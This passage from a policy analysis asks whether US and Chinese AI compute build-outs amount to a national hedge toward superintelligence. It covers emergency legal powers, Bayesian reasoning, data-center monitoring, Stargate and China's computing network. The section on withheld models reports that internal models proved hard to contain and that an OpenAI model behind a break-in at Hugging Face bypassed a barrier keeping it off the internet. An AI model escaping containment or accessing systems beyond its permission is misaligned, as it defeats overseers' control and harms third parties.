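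Most hedges need legal power over private chips, since companies own so much of the hardware, but such power is also common. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers'. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the act to buy AI chips for a public cloud. In 2026 the Trump administration expanded the act's use for energy supplies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) set up standing procedures for both emergencies and normal times.

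China has comparable powers. Thorne (2024) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's mobilization system lets the authorities requisition public and private resources in a crisis. The government adopted its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010, and a draft revision would rely more heavily on civilian technology to support military operations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. All these laws serve many purposes and most predate the compute programs, so they make a hedge possible but are not evidence that any country has one.

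A standing plan for a surge is much more specific. It would name the data centers, the order in which customers lose access, who takes over, and the training or research they would begin. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has part of this, recommending agreements with cloud companies to give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. But the stated purpose is to prepare for "a significant conflict", and an army at war would mostly need to run models it already had. A similar agreement that reserved the chips for one enormous training run, or for a fleet of AI researchers, would be strong evidence of a hedge.

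Official statements are usually the weakest sign of a hedge. A government that is hedging will deny that it wants superintelligence, and so will one that has never considered it. A government that talks of winning an AI race can mean selling more software than a rival. Statements become more useful when the government gives something up to back them, as it would by enforcing a limit on automated AI research.

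### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a judgement. When comparing two explanations, it takes this form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

Suppose an analyst wants to know the main reason for an imaginary country's compute program. The numbers in the next table are invented. The second column gives the analyst's starting probability for each explanation, and the later columns give the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that explanation is true.

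| Main reason | Starting probability | Capacity doubles in a year | Military plan for emergency access | Surge plan for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 40% | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Industrial policy | 25% | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Insurance | 20% | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Open race | 10% | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Hedge | 5% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The analyst first learns that capacity has doubled, then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that evidence and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The second column below shows these updated probabilities. The last two columns are alternatives, each showing the probabilities if the analyst then discovers one of the two plans.

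| Main reason | After capacity doubles | Then a military emergency plan | Or a surge plan for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 43% | 26% | 6% |
| Industrial policy | 23% | 21% | 4% |
| Insurance | 16% | 24% | 12% |
| Open race | 13% | 19% | 38% |
| Hedge | 5% | 10% | 40% |

The growth in capacity leaves the probability of a hedge at about 5 percent because all five explanations predict growth. In China, for example, AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026, according to China Daily, but daily use of AI models there had grown more than a thousandfold in two years, so any of the five explanations would have led to a lot of building.

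The surge plan raises the probability of a hedge to 40 percent. The plan is fifty times as likely under a hedge as under profit alone, so the odds of a hedge relative to profit alone go from 8 to 1 against to about 6 to 1 in favor. The plan is much weaker evidence for a hedge over an open race. To distinguish those two, the analyst would need to know whether the chips were still serving customers and whether the government was holding back a project it could start.

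The result depends heavily on the assumption that a country motivated by profit, industrial policy or insurance has only a 1 percent chance of having such a plan. The chance could be higher, because military staffs write plans for many things their governments never intend to do. If it were 10 percent, finding a plan would raise the probability of a hedge only to 20 percent. The analyst would then want to know who approved the plan, whether it had a budget and whether anyone had rehearsed it.

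Failing to find a plan is only weak evidence against a hedge, because governments keep such plans secret. If outsiders would discover a real plan only one time in five, an unsuccessful search would lower the probability of a hedge from 5.3 to 4.9 percent. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is hard to get, so outsiders have to rely mostly on evidence that barely changes the estimate.

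### What outsiders can see

Satellite images can show a data center's construction from cleared land to finished cooling equipment. Epoch AI combines these images with public records to date each phase, and by April 2026 its tracker covered 23 large American sites. Infrared sensors can detect the heat of working machines, and grid and turbine data help show how much power a site could use. Sales and customs records give an idea of who bought the chips.

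None of this shows what the chips compute. A hall full of them looks much the same from above whether they are answering customers' questions, training a model or running AI agents that do research, and steady power use suggests only that they are busy.

An article in AI Frontiers argues that MAIM has an observability problem because chips and data centers are poor guides to progress. A better algorithm or source of data may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 after spending much less than American companies had spent on leading models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A sudden breakthrough is also a danger, and intelligence agencies would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites.

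More aggressive spying could make things worse. An agent who steals information to check on a rival's progress may also be stealing the means to catch up, and the rival can plant false information to seem further behind than it is. *AI Frontiers* also warns that American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service.

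Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposed deterrence regime. They think deterrence would give states a reason to accept inspections and other transparency measures they would otherwise refuse. If a state instead hardened its projects and rejected every request for openness, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions.

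The first part of the reply is fair, since abandoning MAIM would not make it easier to see what rivals are doing in their data centers. But it is also an admission that visibility is poor now, when governments have to interpret the compute programs. Barnett and Scher also think rivals must be able to monitor a red line, and they list the visibility of dangerous AI work as a question that still needs research. It is also risky to infer hostility from secrecy, since a state may harden its data centers because it fears thieves, or refuse inspectors to hide how weak it is.

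### What declarations and inspections would add

If a government declared all its large data centers and the number of chips in each, other states could compare the total with records of chip production and sales. A large discrepancy would suggest hidden sites. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no big undeclared data centers. The institute therefore wants intelligence agencies to track chips independently, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA.

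Inside a declared site, meters on the power supply might reveal the type of work without exposing the data. Secure hardware in the chips could support an owner's claims about how the chips are used. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of jobs and check the results against the owner's report. They could also have a trusted AI system examine sensitive records and give a short answer before its memory is wiped. None of these methods is mature. IFP reports that, by one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification.

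Even with better meters, a reading that ruled out a large training run would not rule out automated research, because AI research agents run on inference, as chatbots do. Rerunning the workloads or inspecting records could help distinguish research from chatbot use, but would reveal more secret information than metering does.

Inspections would mainly improve the evidence on two of the five conditions in the test for a hedge, nearness and restraint. They could show that a country had no fleet fit for a dash toward superintelligence, or that it had one and was using it for ordinary work. They would rarely reveal that a cabinet had chosen to keep an option open, because evidence of that choice is in government offices rather than data centers. But regular inspections would make a surge harder to start unnoticed, and an agreement could require notice before a government displaced a large share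 of its commercial users.

### How such judgements go wrong

Iraq shows that a reasonable suspicion can still lead to a false positive. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Important evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most of the agencies believed were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, which Iraq had made before from tubes of the same size. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate's main conclusion.

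The specialists were right about the tubes. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, less than two weeks after the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

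Analysts had given the tubes the weight that a surge plan has in the worked example, although a country that only wanted rockets was at least as likely to buy them. They made a similar mistake about secrecy. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and many people took this as a sign that it had something to hide. The Survey Group found that Saddam had also wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons of mass destruction. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by expecting evidence that Iraq did *not* have such weapons. Analysts would repeat the error if they counted each new data center in a compute program as preparation and each denial as concealment.

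The alarm in 2002 arose partly because the same agencies had earlier missed a real program in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had also been secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, on a scale that Western intelligence had badly underestimated. One method, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project, relied on large electromagnets. Most experts considered it obsolete, so few were looking for it.

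After that failure, analysts were reluctant to trust an absence of evidence, and by 2002 they had overcorrected. Someone monitoring compute could make either mistake. A research method that needs few chips would be the equivalent of the electromagnets, and a search confined to the largest data centers would probably miss it.

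## The United States: Stargate and federal programs

Private companies own most of the AI compute in the United States, and the federal government mostly helps them build more of it. If the country is hedging, the government must have some way to use those companies' chips for its own purposes. Stargate is the natural place to look for such an arrangement, because the president announced it and its sponsors called it a national security asset.

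### Who owns and pays for Stargate

When Trump introduced Stargate on January 21, 2025, its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. MGX, another of the first investors, has the backing of Abu Dhabi's government. These foreign investors would make Stargate poorly suited to holding a secret American reserve of computing power.

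In practice, Stargate is a series of deals with different owners and lenders. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle supplied the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity. A federal official who wanted those chips would have to deal with Oracle as well as OpenAI.

A much larger deal followed in August 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate the campus, and plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The deal is relevant here whether or not it carries the Stargate name, because OpenAI and SoftBank are Stargate's two lead partners.

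Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus. If OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy found no other tenant and had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss. A government that wanted a claim on the campus could have offered this guarantee itself in exchange for priority access.

The idea of a federal guarantee had come up before, in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing. She then withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centers, but that it would make sense for governments to build and own "a strategic national reserve of computing power," which the United States did not have.

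Washington has contributed to Stargate mainly through political support and faster approvals. At the launch, Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build their own power plants. In return, he sought a commitment on electricity prices, and in March 2026 OpenAI, Oracle and five other companies promised that new data centers would not raise them for households, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). This suggests that speed may not be the administration's only priority.

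### What is running and what is planned

The capacity that Stargate's partners have announced is several times what OpenAI had running at the last full count.

| Capacity | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole fleet, from all suppliers | 1.9 GW | Running at the end of 2025 |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world | 0.95 GW | Running in September 2026 |
| Stargate sites announced by September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW | Planned total, of which part of Abilene was running |
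| Ohio campus, first phase | 0.8 GW | Due in 2028 |
| Ohio campus, complete | 10 GW | Construction through 2032 |

The figures for running capacity are Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts include computing it rents from Microsoft and others outside Stargate, so Stargate's share at the end of 2025 was smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computers). No Stargate site can have been larger than that in September 2026. The planned figures come from the companies, which have an incentive to announce large numbers.

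At OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the first phase in Ohio would hold about 700,000 H100-equivalents and the complete campus about 9 million. Chips installed in the 2030s will probably do much more computation with the same power. At 40 percent of peak performance, a training run of 10^28 operations would have taken about 170 days on OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, compared with about 32 days on a campus of 9 million H100-equivalents.

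Only machines that are running, or soon will be, affect how near the country is to superintelligence. A government that decided on a dash in December 2026 would get no computing power from the Ohio campus until 2028. The campus could still be part of a hedge, since a hedger may plan to shorten its breakout time later. But a company that expected to have customers for twenty years would also sign a lease that runs into the 2040s.

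### Federal sites and computers

HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes three orders on AI that Trump signed on July 23, 2025. One deals with political bias in the AI that agencies buy, one with exports, and one with permits for data centers. The order on permits applies to AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, and to the power lines and plants that serve them. It shortens environmental reviews, allows federal loans and grants, and opens some federal and military land to private developers.

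The federal land could matter most for a hedge, because a government that leases out land can write conditions into the lease, including priority access to the chips in an emergency. The day after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The government could get such a condition more easily at these sites than at Abilene, where it is not the landlord. But the department presented the policy as a way to use land that already had energy infrastructure, and leasing land to a developer does not by itself give the government any computing power.

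The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the largest federal program that would use AI computing directly. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one research platform, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the department also had to identify available federal computing, including cloud services suitable for training AI, and had 120 days to catalog useful datasets. In December, officials met with 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.

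Trump's order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Its platform is meant to train models on scientific data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The administration expected results in materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. This work differs from the crash program for AGI that a congressional commission had recommended a year earlier, although the Manhattan Project comparison makes the two sound alike.

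A system that automates laboratory science could help with a later bid for superintelligence, especially if the government used the system's agents for AI research. An inventory of federal computers would also help. Neither is good evidence that the government plans such a bid, because any government that wanted faster science from its laboratories would begin the same way.

The federal computers are also small by the standards of the leading companies. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulates nuclear weapons and has about 44,000 processors that each roughly match an H100 at 16-bit precision. In October 2025 the Department of Energy and Nvidia announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 newer chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the two machines would equal about 1.5 percent of the world's compute in May 2026.

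Solstice could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months if it ran at 40 percent of peak speed and scientists stopped using it for anything else. A training run of 10^28 operations would take it more than three years. The government would therefore have to use private chips for any serious attempt to reach superintelligence quickly.

### What Washington means by "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A foreign government could easily read this as an announcement that the United States was building superintelligence.

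The legal text does not support that reading. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, points out that the order defines SI using an existing law's definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. Wiley concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. Existing laws, rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

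The order's history also suggests that it changed a name rather than set the goal of a secret weapons program, since Trump put the term to a public vote. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly the week before the order that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

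The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. The change would remain in name only if the new definition covered the same software as before, but if it required abilities far beyond those of humans, official talk of winning at SI would become much closer to a stated aim of building superintelligence.

Since the order, the administration has used the new term in more ambitious statements. Its website si.gov, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, carries the statements "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." and "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". The latter nearly repeats a sentence from the July 2025 AI Action Plan, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) also opens with a race for global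 dominance in AI.

The claim about a race is older than the new name, and its meaning was fairly clear before the change. The race was to have the largest industry, which would bring control over standards as well as economic and security benefits. The same website invites schoolchildren to become "SI ready", a phrase nobody would use for superintelligence in the technical sense.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He described its job as coordinating federal work so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). No country has superintelligence, so "continues" only makes sense if he means AI in general.

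Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and he and his three co-leaders report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Someone planning a secret dash to superintelligence might choose an intelligence chief to lead it, but the co-leaders seem less suited to that purpose. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists them as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business; the Pentagon's technology chief; and the director of the federal personnel office, which manages the civil service. The energy secretary, whose laboratories have the government's largest computers, is not among them.

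Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will also consult consumer, public-interest and religious groups. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump did not say what powers it would have. As announced, it looks like a committee that will settle policy between agencies. It would matter much more if it had a budget for computing or authority over private data centers.

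### What the companies want

OpenAI's stated goal is superintelligence in the technical sense. In his essay *Reflections* (2025), published the month Stargate launched, Altman wrote that the company was starting to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), published that June, he wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

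In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips. Its goal for a fully automated AI researcher was March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. If it succeeded, it would be close to the fully autonomous AI research that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to treat as the trigger for sabotage.

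Other American developers have similar aims. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers other terms to "superintelligence", but after the White House meeting in September 2026 he said that the companies had to cooperate to "win safely". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes him as the most vocal advocate of pacing the development of the most advanced models.

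It is reasonable to believe that OpenAI means to build superintelligence, because it has committed to a 20-year lease and is trying to automate its own research. Its chief executive's stated ambition may also be a sales pitch, since "superintelligence" attracts investors and researchers. It is harder to tell whether the US government has adopted the goal or could take over the project.

### What the government could order

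The Defense Production Act is the government's best tool for getting private compute quickly. It lets a president give federal orders priority and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The act's broad definition of national defense covers energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could probably argue that the definition also covers a race against a foreign superintelligence, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments.

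Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for a service it does not normally provide. A cloud company that rents out chips would have trouble refusing an order for them. OpenAI would have a better case for refusing, because it sells access to its models and rents most of its chips from others. The government might find it simpler to send the order to Oracle, which would have to run the government's jobs before OpenAI's.

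Congress also excluded "contracts of employment" from the act. The government could therefore get the machines ahead of other customers but could not order OpenAI's researchers to work for it. This exclusion matters a great deal because research is probably a tighter limit than chips. Some researchers might volunteer, but others have strong views about safety or military work and could resign.

A president can use the act to have the government's orders filled first, but the government must still pay for the chips. At the Carnegie model's opening price of about $10 an hour per chip, renting a million new chips for a year would cost about $88 billion. The government might negotiate a lower price, but it would still need money from Congress, and the request would be hard to hide.

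Seizing data centers would be harder. The act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A surviving section of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so it fits a tank factory better than a data center. Congress could pass a new law quickly in an emergency, but a hedge that depends on Congress doing so is weak.

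Existing contracts give the government much less computing than a dash would need. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At the same rental price, $200 million would rent about 2,300 new chips for a year. The contracts were for developing and using AI in military work, not for reserving a fleet of chips for one enormous training run.

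The government has also given up a useful legal power over private AI. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and the locations of very large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A government that was quietly counting on private chips would want to know where they were, what they were used for and how quickly it could take them over. It could learn some of this from intelligence agencies and suppliers, but it would be strange for a government with that plan to drop the reporting requirement.

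Since then, the government has mostly relied on cooperation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June Trump signed an order that "encourages" developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further voluntary framework for government review in August. Officials could learn from these arrangements that a company was getting close to superintelligence, but the arrangements do not let them choose what the company trains next.

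The industry accord of September 29 adds no control over compute either. Under it, companies should have strong internal controls on their models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Oracle and SoftBank, which own or control much of the hardware OpenAI uses, did not sign.

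Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Zuckerberg described it as a start, so stricter terms may follow. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the same event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

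### Models that the labs hold back

American companies may be showing some restraint without a government order. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported on November 24 that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

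The companies postponed the release of finished models, not the further research and training that would produce a superintelligence. They therefore only superficially resemble a state at the nuclear threshold, which has the dangerous material in storage and has postponed the final step. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own use, it can use the model for AI research with no outsider watching, which would speed up the dash toward superintelligence. Staff were discussing such a policy for future models.

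Stopping training would be real restraint. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies were describing what they might do, and both were talking about safety. An actual incident supports the concern. Deutscher reports that an OpenAI model behind a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet.

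This counts as government restraint only if officials asked for it or would enforce it. Trump, however, opposes efforts to slow AI because they could help China, according to The American Bazaar. Axios's report would be evidence of a hedge if Washington had privately asked the labs to stop before automating their research and kept their models ready for use in a crisis, but nothing in the report suggests that this happened.

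The withheld models affect estimates of breakout time. Outsiders usually judge how close a country is to breakout by its public models. If American companies keep their best models to themselves for many months, these estimates will understate American capabilities, and rivals will have to guess by how much.

### The five conditions

The United States may well meet the nearness condition. It has leading AI companies and millions of chips, so the breakout time of one year to more than fifteen applies to it, and the withheld models make the short end somewhat more plausible. However, that range assumes the government already directs the chips. The government would first need to issue orders, find the money, deal with lawsuits and persuade researchers to take part. This might take weeks in a recognized emergency but could easily take a year otherwise, and a year's delay would double the shortest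 breakout time.

There is no good public evidence that the US government is deliberately supporting compute as a hedge toward superintelligence. In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it US policy to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of its security, its economy and people's well-being (Federal Register, 2025). A government with that policy would want plenty of compute even if nobody in it had thought about a later bid for superintelligence. The permits, the federal land and the Genesis Mission all fit this simpler explanation, and profit explains most of what the companies have built.

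The United States does not meet the condition of restraint, at least on the public record. The government has no rule against automated AI research and no cap on training. It has not begun its own attempt to build superintelligence, but it encourages companies that say they are trying to. A government serious about stopping short of superintelligence would at least need a way to prevent OpenAI from building it before the government had decided to pursue it.

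Denial is more clearly absent. The administration has not told other countries that it isn't seeking superintelligence, and its website declares that it intends to win the race for "Super Intelligence". Although the term there means AI in general, the declaration is more likely to alarm other countries than reassure them. The new vocabulary would also make a real denial hard to express, because an American diplomat who told China that the United States was not building super intelligence would, in official usage, be saying that it was not building AI.

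The US government has only partial control over the country's AI computing capacity. It can require companies to fill its orders first, buy computing, attach conditions to the use of federal land, and ask Congress for more authority or money. But it does not own the capacity it would need, and its legal powers apply more easily to chips than to the people who know how to use them. Its control would be strongest in a war or an obvious emergency. A secret rush to superintelligence, without a new law or new money, would be very hard to carry out on privately owned machines.

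### An open race, or an option on private capacity

The United States may be racing openly rather than hedging. The president, the government on its website, and the companies all say the country is in a race, and the companies are building as fast as they can. Narang would expect a country this powerful to sprint if its leaders agreed on the goal.

But the government and the companies use similar words for different goals. OpenAI says it is racing for superintelligence, while the government is openly racing to have the world's leading AI industry. A government that was itself racing for superintelligence would probably not promote exports of American chips and models, leave the financing to SoftBank and Nvidia, or ask data center companies to protect household electricity bills. Washington benefits from the companies' race and does little to slow it, but it has not made superintelligence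 a national goal.

A rival might not care whether the US government or a company first set out to build superintelligence. If OpenAI built one in Texas, China would face an American superintelligence either way. The Chinese government may therefore treat official approval of the companies' project as if the US government had adopted it. This gives other governments good reason to treat the American build-out as a race when they plan their own policies, though it does not show that the US government has chosen to race.

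The counter-view is that Washington has arranged for private investors to build and pay for the fleet, while keeping the option to take over near the end. On this view, the lack of federal money is a sign of good planning. The emergency powers already exist, early access to models would help officials judge when to act, and an intelligence chief now coordinates policy. The AI Action Plan also recommended giving the military priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Each of these would be useful to a government that wanted such an option.

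The counter-view is more convincing as an account of how a hedge could work than as an account of what the government has done. The emergency laws predate the AI boom. Washington gave up mandatory reports on large training runs, settled for an accord it cannot enforce, and let the Ohio campus go ahead with a private guarantor. A government designing an option on private compute could have asked for reporting or priority access in any of these cases.

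The government has an option in the loose sense that any powerful state can call on its industry in a crisis. The best evidence that officials keep this option on purpose would be where the government has bargaining power, such as in leases on federal land, contracts that reserve whole clusters for its use, or a budget for the Super Intelligence Force. A secret surge plan could exist, and outsiders would probably miss it. Judging by the public evidence, the American build-out is mainly a private race toward superintelligence that the government encourages for its own reasons.

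## China: East Data West Computing and the national computing network

China's central government decides which regions get much of the country's computing capacity, and state-owned companies are among the biggest builders. It therefore seems better placed than the US government to direct national computing capacity toward superintelligence. But its main program began as a way to save land and electricity, and the official capacity totals include a lot of hardware that would be of little use for training a very large model.

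### From a regional plan to a national network

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense think tank, traces East Data West Computing to a planning commission paper of March 2020. The government launched the project in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It followed three national schemes that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. Planners wanted to send data to places with cheap power.

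The project's eight hubs are whole regions. Four have most of the users: the areas around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, the Hong Kong and Guangdong area, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have plenty of energy but few users. The large data centers are in ten clusters within the hubs. In Inner Mongolia, wind and solar power costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

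Sending work west adds network latency, so planners sort jobs by how much delay they can tolerate. An official quoted in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane, and puts film rendering and the training of large models in the ordinary lanes. The plan therefore moves west the kind of training that a dash to superintelligence would need, but it does so because training can tolerate delay and uses a lot of electricity.

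The other aim was regional development. Qingyang, a poor city in Gansu, had no large server halls when it joined the project in 2021, but it planned 22 new data center buildings for 2026 alone. Some early building went badly. A trade association in Beijing reported in 2025 that many western centers mostly stored data, and analysts began to call the project East Data West Storage. Renting a fairly slow private line to the east cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which was three-quarters of the total cost of some jobs. This expense cancelled much of the saving on electricity.

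The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, continues the project and calls for a single national computing network. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains the network as an efficiency measure. American export controls limit the supply of the best chips, and Beijing can do little to speed up its own chip makers, so it is trying to get more from the hardware it has. The plan also tightens central control over where local governments build data centers, after many built them with little regard for demand.

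In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground urban pipes and logistics. This is consistent with the government regarding computing as a utility, which is how officials describe it. The list is not evidence of a reserve, though a utility could also be used to hide one.

### What the capacity figure measures

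Xinhua puts China's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning hardware for AI, at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The figure seems to be for 16-bit numbers. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, labels the official count for March as 16-bit, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) has the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) giving the same number for that month. The conversion is then simple:

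2,185 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

That is roughly a tenth of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world in May. At the end of 2025 the official Chinese count was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That converts to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using.

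Older official figures were calculated on a different basis. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS for ordinary servers, supercomputers and AI hardware combined, with AI hardware making up 35 percent. Hanso gives these totals at 32-bit precision. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) puts the total at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of AI computing. Six months later, the ministry reported 788 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*.

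| Date | Official count (EFLOPS) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 | All computing, apparently at 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | 90 | The AI part of that total |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | AI computing |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | AI computing at 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | AI computing, from two official bodies |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | AI computing |
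| 2030 | 9,800 | Target for AI computing |

Most of the jump from 90 to 788 in the first half of 2025 probably comes from the change of precision rather than new hardware, since an H100 does about fifteen times as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. Comparing the 2024 figure with the latest one would therefore overstate the growth in Chinese capacity, making it look nearly thirtyfold in under two years. The counts since June 2025 are more consistent, but official figures still differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure for June 2026 about a tenth higher than the ministry's.

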